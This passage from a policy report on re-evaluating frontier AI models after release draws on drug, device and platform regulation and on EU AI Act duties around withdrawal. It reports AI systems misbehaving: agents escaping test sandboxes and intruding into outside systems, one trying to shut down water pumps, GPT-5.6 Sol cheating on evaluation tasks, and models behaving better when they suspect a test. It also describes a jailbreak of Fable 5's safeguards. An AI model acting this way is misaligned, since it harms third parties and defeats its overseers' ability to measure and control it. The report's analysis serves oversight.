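MDCG also says that each reporting period should start on the day the previous one ends, so that no data is missed between reports. If a manufacturer significantly changes an older device certified under earlier EU rules, the guidance treats it as a new device, normally with a new schedule. An AI provider could similarly restart its schedule when it puts a new checkpoint into service, if it fully evaluates the checkpoint first. Otherwise, it could postpone a test indefinitely by making frequent changes.

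Article 88 of the regulation adds a statistical trigger, known as trend reporting. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The manufacturer must state in advance how often it expects these events, how it will test for an increase, and over what period, so that it can't choose a method later to make the complaints look normal.

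For example, suppose a manufacturer expects 20 complaints a quarter and treats a count as significant if one at least that high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If complaints arrive independently, the trigger is 29 complaints. If the true rate then rises by half, the manufacturer has about a 60% chance of reaching the trigger in any one quarter. But if it expects only two complaints a quarter, the trigger is six, and the chance of detecting the same proportional rise falls to about 8%.

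Trend reporting therefore suits events that happen often. An AI provider could use it for successful jailbreaks or complaints about dangerous medical advice, but would have to adjust the expected count for the number of users.

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI device can ask FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make after approval, how it will develop and test each one, and how the changes could affect safety. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any change outside the plan may need a new review.

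If a regulator and a company agree in advance on which changes need approval, they don't have to interpret the term "substantially modified", which the US state laws on frontier AI leave undefined. A frontier AI provider might agree that it could release a new checkpoint without new approval if the scores on a fixed set of hacking and biology tests rose by no more than a stated margin. This method works best for narrow changes, such as retraining a program to read scans from a new type of scanner, because the manufacturer knows what to test. Further training of a general-purpose model can add unplanned abilities, which tests for only the intended changes will miss.

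In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a lighter schedule for devices. Manufacturers of class IIb and class III devices would update their reports after the first year and then every two years. The proposal would also remove the five-year limit on device certificates but keep some scheduled scrutiny, as with medicines, by having the bodies that certify devices carry out periodic reviews.

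The longer interval matters little if incident and trend reports reveal most problems first, but otherwise it exposes patients to undetected problems for twice as long.

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, the companies that run them must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Article 34 also requires an assessment before a company launches any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. An independent auditor checks the company's compliance every year.

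The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and the companies had to complete their first assessments by the end of August. The public could not read most of the reports until November 2024, about 15 months later, because companies publish them only after the audit. By then, the second assessments were already due. If AI providers published with the same delay, and OpenAI kept releasing models at its recent pace, a model would have about six successors before the public could read its assessment.

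Civil society groups that examined the first reports complained that companies wrote mainly about harmful content posted by users and much less about how the platforms' design might cause harm. They also found too few measurements to judge whether the companies' safeguards worked. Companies reported on time, but the yearly deadline did not make their reports informative, so a rule for AI models would also have to specify which results a report must contain.

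The duty to assess new functions had a clearer effect. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app's rewards programme gave users points for watching videos and liking posts. The Commission opened formal proceedings that month because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, before the launch. TikTok suspended the programme within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

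If the rules had required only annual assessments, TikTok would not have had to assess the rewards until August, about four months after the launch. The trigger allowed the Commission to act within weeks. It helped that anyone could see the new app, whereas a regulator would need an AI provider to tell it about a new checkpoint or a higher token limit.

The trigger still depends on the company's judgement about what counts as "critical". In January 2026, the Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks before adding functions of Grok, an AI chatbot, to its platform. A regulator could reduce these disputes by listing functions that always count as critical. An AI rule might list web browsing, control of a computer, and fine-tuning by customers.

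### Where the comparison fails

A medicine's composition stays the same, so every new patient adds evidence about the same product. Regulators know far more about it after five years than they did at approval, which is the main argument for reviewing it less often. But if an AI provider replaced a model's checkpoint every four weeks, a six-monthly report would cover six or seven versions, none with more than four weeks of use. A long record under one name would then be a weak reason to review the model less often.

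The harms also differ in number. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000 and a million people would eventually take it, so about 100 would have the reaction. If regulators recognise the pattern after 20 cases and withdraw the drug, they can prevent most of the other 80. Regulators accept some early harm in exchange for information that protects later patients.

This exchange is unacceptable when the first case could be a catastrophe. If a model had a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause one, there would still be a 99% chance that the first year passed without one. Ruling out a risk that large at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 300 years of use without a catastrophe, added up across all models with the same risk. Monitoring can find near misses during that time, but a regulator has to test the model to find out whether it could help build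 a weapon.

The comparison holds much better for common and less severe harms. If a chatbot gives one user in 10,000 dangerous medication advice, a service with 100 million users will produce about 10,000 cases, and the provider can detect a change in that rate with the same methods drug and device regulators use. A drafter could therefore borrow weekly screening and trend reporting for these harms, and still require direct tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

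People who misuse AI also adapt, whereas most drug side effects occur without anyone trying to cause them. Antibiotics are the closest parallel among medicines, because bacteria evolve resistance to a drug that has not changed. Hospital laboratories routinely test old antibiotics against bacteria from current patients instead of waiting for the next safety report. In the same way, an evaluator would test an unchanged model's safeguards against the latest jailbreaks.

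## Carrying out a re-evaluation and checking that it was done

When a re-evaluation is due, the tester first has to establish exactly what customers are using. The tester should record the checkpoint's hash, the provider's system prompt, the harness, the tools, the token limit and every active safeguard. If customers get different set-ups, the tester should start with the most capable one.

The worked timeline for the EU Code included a near miss in which an agent tried to shut down a water company's pumps. To investigate it, the tester needs the set-up the water company was using that day, but the provider may be selling a different one by the time the test begins.

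The test environment needs checking too. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations after a misconfiguration at Irregular, a testing partner, gave it real internet access in what should have been a simulation. Before loading the model, a tester can check for this fault in minutes by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment. That check would not reveal an unknown software flaw like the one OpenAI's agents used to escape.

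### Restating the old verdict

The tester then writes down the earlier verdict and the conditions it depended on. Signatories of the EU Code should already have much of this text, because Measure 7.2 calls for their Model Report to list the conditions that would invalidate their case for the model's safety.

Suppose the provider of the model in the pump incident had tested it on 200 simulated office tasks before release and concluded that it does not take destructive actions without asking. That conclusion depends on the assumption that customers use the model for office work, but the incident involved pumps. If the tester repeated the 200 tasks, the model would probably pass again and the tester would learn nothing about the near miss. The tester needs new tasks with simulated industrial equipment.

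METR had previously found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create danger from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating outside human control. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it therefore had to decide whether the model was only an incremental step. METR found no critical changes in the model's architecture, affordances or training incentives. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and kept its low-risk verdict.

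GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a new model, but a provider could use the same method for a new checkpoint of an old one. The method takes less work because the tester examines only what might have changed. However, METR's verdict covered only those two dangers and provided no evidence about others, such as biological weapons. Its estimate of the time horizon also ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, so a doubling in ability could go undetected.

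### Light and full tests

A light test is suitable when the old conditions seem to hold and only need confirming, for example after a small round of extra training. A full test is necessary when a condition has failed or the original tests never covered the danger. The tester should decide in advance which light-test results would lead to a full test, because a busy team may otherwise find reasons to dismiss an awkward score.

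The model usually stays on sale while the tests run. In the invented example used for the interval formula, a dangerous change does $64 million of expected harm a year. Over a four-week test, that comes to about $4.9 million if the problem is real, or $1.2 million on average if one alarm in four is real. A temporary restriction, such as removing one tool, is worth imposing until the results arrive if it costs less than the expected harm over that period.

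Published figures for time and cost depend heavily on the kind of test. Under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and METR's study of Anthropic's internal monitoring took one person three weeks. Computing can cost little by comparison. At the roughly $10 per run AISI reported for its cyber tasks, 100 attempts at each of ten tasks would cost about $10,000.

### Telling a changed model from a changed test

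A re-evaluation combines the original tests with new ones, and it should involve at least as much elicitation as the original evaluation. If evaluators allowed 50 million tokens per task at release but only 10 million now, a lower score may simply reflect the smaller budget. Evaluators do not have to reuse every prompt, since a prompt that suits one checkpoint may work badly with the next.

If the provider has kept a working copy of the version tested at release, the tester can run both versions on both tests. The table gives three invented sets of results, as successes out of 100 attempts.

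| Release version, original test | Release version, new test | Current version, original test | Current version, new test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 | 31 | 56 | The test or its tools improved |
| 30 | 32 | 54 | 57 | The model changed |
| 30 | 33 | 34 | 60 | The model gained an ability that only the new test brings out |

When two results each come from 100 attempts, a gap of less than about 13 successes could easily be due to chance. Running all four combinations on ten tasks would cost about $40,000 at AISI's price, which is small compared with the harm a wrong verdict could do. A rule should therefore require providers to keep the release version working for as long as the model is on sale.

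The scoring can also change between tests, especially if another AI model grades the answers and its provider has updated it. To check for this, the tester can regrade the saved answers from the first evaluation with the new grading process. Any difference in scores comes from the grading, because the answers are the same.

### Testing the safeguards separately

Testers should measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, then try to defeat the safeguards with the model in its normal configuration. If they test only the complete product and a filter blocks every dangerous request, the score will stay the same even if the model has become far more capable, and the provider will find out only when somebody gets past the filter.

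Testing that finds no successful jailbreaks can also miss a substantial risk. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, so testers should have time to adapt their methods instead of working through a fixed list of prompts.

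### The decision and the record

Once it has the results, the provider has to decide whether to leave the model on sale as it is, restrict it, add safeguards or withdraw it. Under the Code, it decides by comparing the risks with the criteria it has specified for acceptable risk. It should not loosen those criteria after seeing the results.

The right response depends on where the danger arises. If the agent interferes with pumps only when it can send commands without approval, the provider can require a person to approve each command. If the danger appears in every set-up and testers keep defeating the safeguards, restrictions will not help much and withdrawing the model is safer. Withdrawal, however, creates further duties and leaves customers to find a replacement. A provider that adds a safeguard should retest the model with that safeguard before relying on it.

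Whoever makes decisions about a re-evaluation should not be someone whose launch depends on the result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The Code also requires providers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The need for computing power is easy to overlook, and a re-evaluation may require the same machines as the training of the next model.

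The final record should include the version, the set-up, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, every result, and who made the decision and why. It should also list what would invalidate the new verdict, so that the next tester has a starting point. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced by Zacherl, requires signatories to keep old versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release. A drafter could apply the same period to re-evaluation records.

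### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

A careful record can still contain a number that means very little. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's limited release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating meant breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take humans from a few minutes to a day.

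METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
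| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and the tasks are the same. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loophole. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving these attempts out removed data from some of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this capable. R&D World gives the resulting confidence interval as 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

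METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The two higher figures also depend on extending a trend past the available data, because they are well beyond the day or so that METR's longest tasks take a human. METR could reclassify only the cheating it detected, so any cheating it missed would count as success under all three rules.

If a safety framework treated a 40-hour horizon as dangerous, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two. If one tester counted cheating as failure at release and another excluded cheating attempts six months later, their reports would show a sixfold gain even if the model had not changed. A re-evaluation should therefore keep the original scoring rule for comparison and also report the results under the alternatives. If the choice of rule changes the verdict, the tester should close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

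A model that cheats on tests by exploiting loopholes may do the same when a customer gives it a badly specified job, so the tester should record how often the model cheats as well as how the cheating affects its score.

### Saturated tests, leaked tests and models that recognise them

AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks were saturated for Mythos Preview. A saturated test can still show a loss of ability, so the tester can keep a few such tasks to check that the equipment works, but needs harder ones to measure a gain.

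If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may memorize the answers. Evaluators can look for this by testing both the release version and the current version on the old questions and on freshly written ones. Suppose the release version scores 50% on both sets, which suggests that they are about equally hard. If the current version scores 80% on the old questions but 50% on the new ones, it has probably memorized the old answers without becoming more capable.

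A leak of this kind makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a leaked safeguard test makes it look safer, because the model may have learned to refuse only the exact requests in the test. Testers should keep some questions private and replace any they have had to show the provider.

A model may also behave better when a detail in the task, such as an obviously invented company name, suggests that it is a test. To check for this, testers can give the model two versions of the same task, one artificial and one built from anonymised records of real use. For the pump incident, they could replay the June session with simulated pumps. If the model behaves well in the artificial version but badly in the replay, the replay is the better indication of how it will behave for customers.

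Reading the model's reasoning may also show that it suspected a test, but this method could become less useful. Uuk reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the claims are true, comparing behaviour across realistic and artificial tasks will matter more, because it does not depend on what the model writes about its motives.

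### Checking the provider's results

A provider's records can look complete even if it carried out a re-evaluation badly or never finished it. An inspector can check by rerunning a random sample of the tests, as *Certified Safe* proposes. If a provider has misreported ten results out of 200, rerunning 20 tests gives a 66% chance of including at least one misreported result, and rerunning 50 gives a 95% chance. The inspector also needs to run each test enough times to tell a misreported result from ordinary variation.

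An outside evaluator has to be free to change the prompts, tools and token limits, because rerunning the provider's own scripts would reproduce the low scores caused by weak elicitation without revealing the problem. The inspector should also confirm that the hash in the record matches that of the version now in service.

### The AI Office's powers

In the EU, the AI Office can check a provider's work by demanding information under Article 91 of the AI Act and, if the answers are insufficient, by evaluating the model under Article 92. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can evaluate a model even before release. Article 93 covers corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrictions on the model's availability in the EU.

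Article 101 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. According to Mondaq, a provider can also be fined for giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, so one that skipped a re-evaluation takes a further risk if it tries to hide this from the Office.

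Outsiders can prompt the Office to act. Companies that build products on a model have a legal right to complain about its provider, which could help when a model starts to behave differently under the same name. Mätzler adds that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a reporting channel for these companies and a tool for whistleblowers, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

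### The requests of August 2026 and what followed

The Office's first formal requests almost certainly went out on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on requests the Commission had made that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported a spokesman's confirmation on the same day.

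The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, and also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv reports that it asked how much access providers give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

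Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A compliance officer should not take "simple" to mean optional. The simple requests that Mondaq says companies need not answer concern AI systems that the Office supervises directly, not general-purpose models as such. According to Euractiv, companies must answer formal requests, and if a company ignores the first, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

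The Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates them to October, but her account is more direct. The confusion may have arisen because she named both companies in October, along with several Chinese firms, as recipients of information requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

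Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the Office but that it still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Information requests can't fill that gap if the provider never recorded what happened. The Office has to be able to test models and examine logs itself when the answers are incomplete.

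KultureGeek reports that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, the Commission was still assessing them. It had not yet evaluated either company's models, opened the expected formal proceedings or imposed a fine. The open letter that Uuk summarises also urges the Commission to follow up its requests by using its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

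### Who evaluates, and on what terms

The AI Office will probably rely on outside evaluators for much of the technical work, and there may be too few of them. Suppose ten providers each had three models that were re-evaluated every six months, and each re-evaluation took three specialists four weeks. The 60 re-evaluations a year would need 16 full-time specialists, assuming each worked 45 weeks a year. If each of the Code's four compulsory risks needed its own team of that size, the total would be 64 specialists. They would also be in demand for testing new models, often at the companies they are supposed to check.

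In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on the AI Office's July workshop about evaluator qualifications. Participants asked, among other things, how the planned scoring system would measure financial and managerial independence. The Office describes its views as provisional and may publish only parts of the system. Until it settles the criteria, providers have some freedom to decide who counts as qualified.

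Payment by providers is the obvious threat to evaluators' independence. An evaluator that depends on a provider for its next contract has a reason to understate unfavorable findings, and the provider can choose a more lenient evaluator next time. A regulator could reduce this pressure by collecting a fee from every provider and assigning the evaluators itself. Evaluators might then know less about each provider's systems at the start, so their first assignments would take longer.

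Access also limits what evaluators can check. For its test of Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and instructions for setting up OpenAI's own coding harness, so it could examine the model in more than one configuration. But evaluators cannot tell from this kind of access whether customers later receive the same checkpoint, or whether the provider ran the re-evaluations it promised.

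Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could check both. On 27 November, the European Commission invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on this approach. The AI Office wants advice on whether such evaluators should be present continuously, for a fixed term or periodically, and whether they should see internal models, monitoring systems and incident records. It has also raised the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which would make it harder for them to grow too close to the company or move straight into a job there.

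Annual audits, such as those Illinois will require, can cover more companies with fewer people. But an auditor who can spot a missed date may not have the technical skill to tell that a test was too easy, so an audit works best alongside a sample of independent tests.

Confidentiality affects all of these checks. METR disclosed that its posts on Sol and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, because METR had received sensitive information. Some review is reasonable, since a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or explain how to defeat a safeguard. But readers cannot tell what the company removed or whether the removals changed the conclusions. The AI Office has raised the idea that reports by embedded evaluators should indicate what is missing and whether it matters. That would suit ordinary external evaluations too.

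Much of the remaining evidence never reaches the public, including whether a re-evaluation took place. A regulator could require a short public notice giving the date of each re-evaluation, the version tested, the risks covered and the evaluator. Customers could then see whether the model they use is overdue for a test, and researchers could check whether the provider kept to its promised schedule, without seeing anything that would help an attacker.

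## Duties after a model is withdrawn or replaced

Some risks continue after a provider stops selling a model. The provider may still use it internally, and software that the model wrote for a customer may fail a year later. Under the EU rules, some duties end when sales stop and others continue, but some of the timing is unclear. Companies may also call a model "withdrawn" in several different situations.

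### What withdrawal can mean

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions cover AI systems, such as chatbots, but don't mention the models inside them. The article's definition of "placing on the market" does mention general-purpose models, so a provider could argue that they were deliberately left out of the other two.

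That argument is hard to sustain, because *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". "Withdraw" and "recall" presumably have the same meanings for models as for systems, but this is an inference from the wording, not a settled rule.

The definition of "making available on the market" includes models. The term means supplying one for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The table applies this definition to seven situations.

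| Situation | Who can still use the model | Is it still on the EU market? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to new customers | Existing customers | Yes |
| Removed from one product but kept for developers | Developers and their customers | Yes |
| Replaced by a successor but still on sale | All customers | Yes |
| Suspended, with a return possible | The provider's staff, and perhaps a few approved organisations | Unclear |
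| Recalled from the provider's own servers | The provider's staff at most | No |
| Never released but used internally | The provider's staff | No, unless it counts as a version of a model already on sale |
| Open-weight, removed from the provider's download page | Anyone with a copy | Open to argument |

If a provider hosts the model itself, withdrawal and recall are almost the same, because switching off the model ends both new supply and existing use. They differ most for open-weight models, where ending supply does not affect the copies people already have.

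Removing a model from one product does not withdraw it if the provider still supplies it elsewhere. If OpenAI took GPT-5.5 out of ChatGPT and left it in its API, OpenAI would still have to monitor it, even though most people would think the model had gone. The average risk per user might even rise, since developers can connect the model to tools and run it for hours. Such a change in who uses a model could itself be a ground for reassessment under the EU Code.

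A provider can also shelve a model before customers use it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If a company keeps such a model for further training or internal work, the model could still exceed its authorised scope on the company's own systems.

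It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a shelved model. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Pre-training is the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same run as GPT-6 Astra, the Commission would probably regard it as a version of a model already on sale. If it came from a new run, the exclusion might apply, at least while OpenAI used it only for research. This question does not arise under California's SB 53, because its rule on risk summaries covers internal use.

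### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, to a small group of trusted organisations, Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

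The order was an export control that lasted 18 days, until 30 June. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the Department of Commerce had lifted it. Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 had returned worldwide by 1 July. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, after the government approved this on 26 June. Because one version of the model was back in use while the other was still suspended, a rule on suspensions has to identify the version as well as the model.

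Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Before the model returned, Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including eight it names, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, evaluated the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

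This account comes from a company that wanted its model back on sale. The company doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. The figure also covers only one technique, so an attacker who varied the prompts might do better. The comparison with other models is more informative because it suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and because the models are named, so other testers could try them.

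Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

The EU has something closer to such a process. Under Article 93, a request for measures must be necessary and appropriate, and the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A recital reproduced alongside the EU AI Act's *Article 94* adds that providers should have procedural rights from the EU's general law on product enforcement. This process protects a provider from an order based on a misunderstanding, but a dangerous model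 may stay on sale while the discussion continues.

The US order may also have made testing harder. The UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order, as written, barred AISI's foreign staff from using the model. A suspension order should exempt people who need to test the model's safety.

Evidence should also be preserved when a model is suspended. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. The model's suspension was short enough that records from its first three days were still within that period when it returned. If the suspension had lasted more than 30 days, those records could all have been deleted before anyone decided whether to bring the model back. A rule could prevent this by requiring developers to pause routine deletion when a suspension begins.

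Under the EU rules, a suspended model's return does not automatically require a new evaluation. The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time a provider makes a model available, so the full assessment that the Code requires before a model is placed on the market is not due again when the model returns. If the provider found the risks unacceptable, it must complete another round of assessment before proceeding. Otherwise, the Code requires a new assessment only on its usual grounds, such as better testing methods.

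A clearer rule would require a test before any withdrawn model is released again. After a two-week withdrawal, a short test of the repaired safeguard might be enough, provided it included variations on the original attack. After a year, a full evaluation would make more sense because outsiders would have better tools and the old results would be a poor guide.

### Which EU duties end and which continue

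The safety chapter published by the European Commission ends different duties at different times.

| Duty under the Code | When it ends | How clear the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month update | When the model leaves the market or is no longer among the provider's most capable | Clear if the model has left the market |
| Post-market monitoring | When the model retires from the market | Clear for a model that only the provider supplies |
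| Reassessment on stated grounds | No end given | Open to interpretation |
| Safety measures and incident reporting | At the end of the "entire model lifecycle" | No end point defined |
| Security | When the provider publishes or securely deletes the parameters | Clear, apart from an exemption for weaker models |
| Keeping incident records | At least five years after the incident or the record, whichever is later | Clear |
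| Keeping records of evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years after the model reached the market | Clear for a single version |

The main uncertainty is when a model's lifecycle ends. The Commission's guidelines say that the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and covers the model's "development, market availability, and use", but that passage gives no end point.

A provider could argue that the lifecycle ends when it stops supplying the model, because it can no longer see or control what happens to it. It could add that the Commission's three terms were meant to describe the stages of an ordinary product's life, not to create unlimited duties. A regulator could reply that the guidelines list use separately from market availability, which implies that use can continue after the model leaves the market. The Code's glossary supports this reading because its definition of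 use includes use "by the Signatory or other actors". If the regulator is right, the lifecycle of an open-weight model lasts as long as anyone runs a copy.

The regulator's reading fits the wording better, but it isn't settled, because the guidelines do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A compliance officer should plan to keep reporting incidents after withdrawal, at least while the company stores or uses the model.

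The six-month update applies only to models "available on the market", but the rule on reassessing a model when there are reasonable grounds has no such limit. A near miss involving a retired model that staff still use could therefore require a new assessment. However, the monitoring that normally reveals such grounds ends when the model is retired. Providers must still check outside sources for serious incidents, but those sources will rarely mention a near miss inside the company.

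The security duty matters most when a provider stores a model that it no longer sells. The Code counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day reporting deadline applies. The stored copies may include the version with the fewest safeguards, which the provider kept for testing, so a thief could get a more dangerous model than customers had. An inspector checking that a provider has deleted a model should therefore ask about test versions, backups and copies held by cloud companies or evaluators.

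Deleting a model also has a drawback, because nobody can test it again. If investigators later suspected that a deleted model had planted a flaw in a customer's software, they could not rerun the original task with it. One compromise is to keep a single encrypted copy offline for a fixed period and delete the rest.

A model is exempt from the security duty if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption saves providers money on protecting a model that would add little to what criminals already have. But an old model might be worse overall than the best open-weight model and still be better at biology, and the Code does not specify how to compare the two. It would be safer to apply the exemption only if the open-weight model is at least as capable in every risk area the provider has identified.

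The ten-year period for keeping records can be too short for later versions of a model, because it runs from the model's first release under the transparency chapter in Zacherl's edition of the Code. For example, a provider might release a model in 2027 and a version from the same pre-training run in 2030. If both are legally one model, the provider could discard the documentation for the 2030 version in 2037, after only seven years. If an incident occurred in 2036, the provider would have to keep the incident records until at least 2041, but the evaluations needed to interpret them could be gone by then. Counting the ten years from the last day of supply for each version would solve most of this problem.

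Under the Commission's broad idea of a model, a model's lifecycle continues when its provider retires one version and sells another from the same pre-training run under a new name. An incident involving the retired version can then be evidence about the version now on sale. But if another company uses enough computing power to modify the model, that company can become the provider of the result, with duties of its own.

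### Whether lasting duties are worth the cost

People may discover harm only after the provider has withdrawn the model that caused it. OpenAI took weeks to learn of its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. If a provider withdrew a model a month after such an event and stopped looking for harm it had caused, it might never connect the model to the event. The victim would then have no explanation, and the provider might build the same tendency into its next model.

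Duties that continue after withdrawal also cover a model that returns to the market, and they discourage providers from withdrawing a model to end an investigation. Without them, a provider that received a worrying report could withdraw the model, avoid the re-evaluation and release a slightly altered version a month later. The Commission could probably treat that version as the same model, but only if it knew that both came from the same pre-training run.

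The case against lasting duties is strongest for scheduled tests. In the invented example used earlier, the best interval between full tests was about 4.2 months. If withdrawal cut the expected harm from an undetected problem to 1% of its earlier level, the best interval would be ten times as long, or about three and a half years. If nobody used the model and nobody could steal it, regulators would have almost no reason to require tests. The money and evaluators would do more good on models that people still use.

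Lasting duties give a provider a reason to keep selling a risky model only if compliance costs more after withdrawal than during sales. This answers another objection, that a provider that has to pay for compliance either way may prefer to keep earning revenue. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year while a model is on sale and $500,000 a year afterwards. Withdrawal still saves $4.5 million a year, so the remaining duty gives the provider no reason to keep selling.

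If a rule required a full evaluation costing, say, $10 million whenever a provider withdrew a model, the provider might delay withdrawal until sales had almost stopped. A brief notice to the regulator would cost much less, and could give the date, the versions affected, the reason, and whether any copies would remain in use. The Code's reporting measures do not specifically require such a notice, so the AI Office might learn about a withdrawal from the press.

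Providers also have a financial incentive to delete a model's parameters or publish them, since either ends the duty to keep the model secure. Publication can make the risk permanent. The Code limits this by allowing a provider to make a model available only if its risks are acceptable. A rule could also require a new evaluation before anyone publishes a retired model's parameters, since the original finding that the risks were acceptable may have relied on safeguards that downloaders can remove.

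### What is left to do about open-weight models

The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming" to recover or disable a system, so an unsuccessful attempt can still qualify. If the same definition applies to models, a provider could comply with a recall request for an open-weight model even if thousands of copies remained in use.

The provider can still remove its own download page, ask other websites to remove copies, warn the companies it knows are using the model, and publish a safer version. The Code's examples of safety measures include offering tools that others can use to reduce a model's risks, such as a filter for dangerous requests. These steps work best with businesses, which generally want to avoid harm and protect their reputations, while criminals will ignore the warning and keep their copies.

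A recall that removes 99% of 100,000 copies of a model would greatly reduce accidents, but the remaining 1,000 copies may belong mainly to the people most likely to misuse the model, and any of them could share it again. A regulator should therefore not measure a recall's success only by the number of copies removed.

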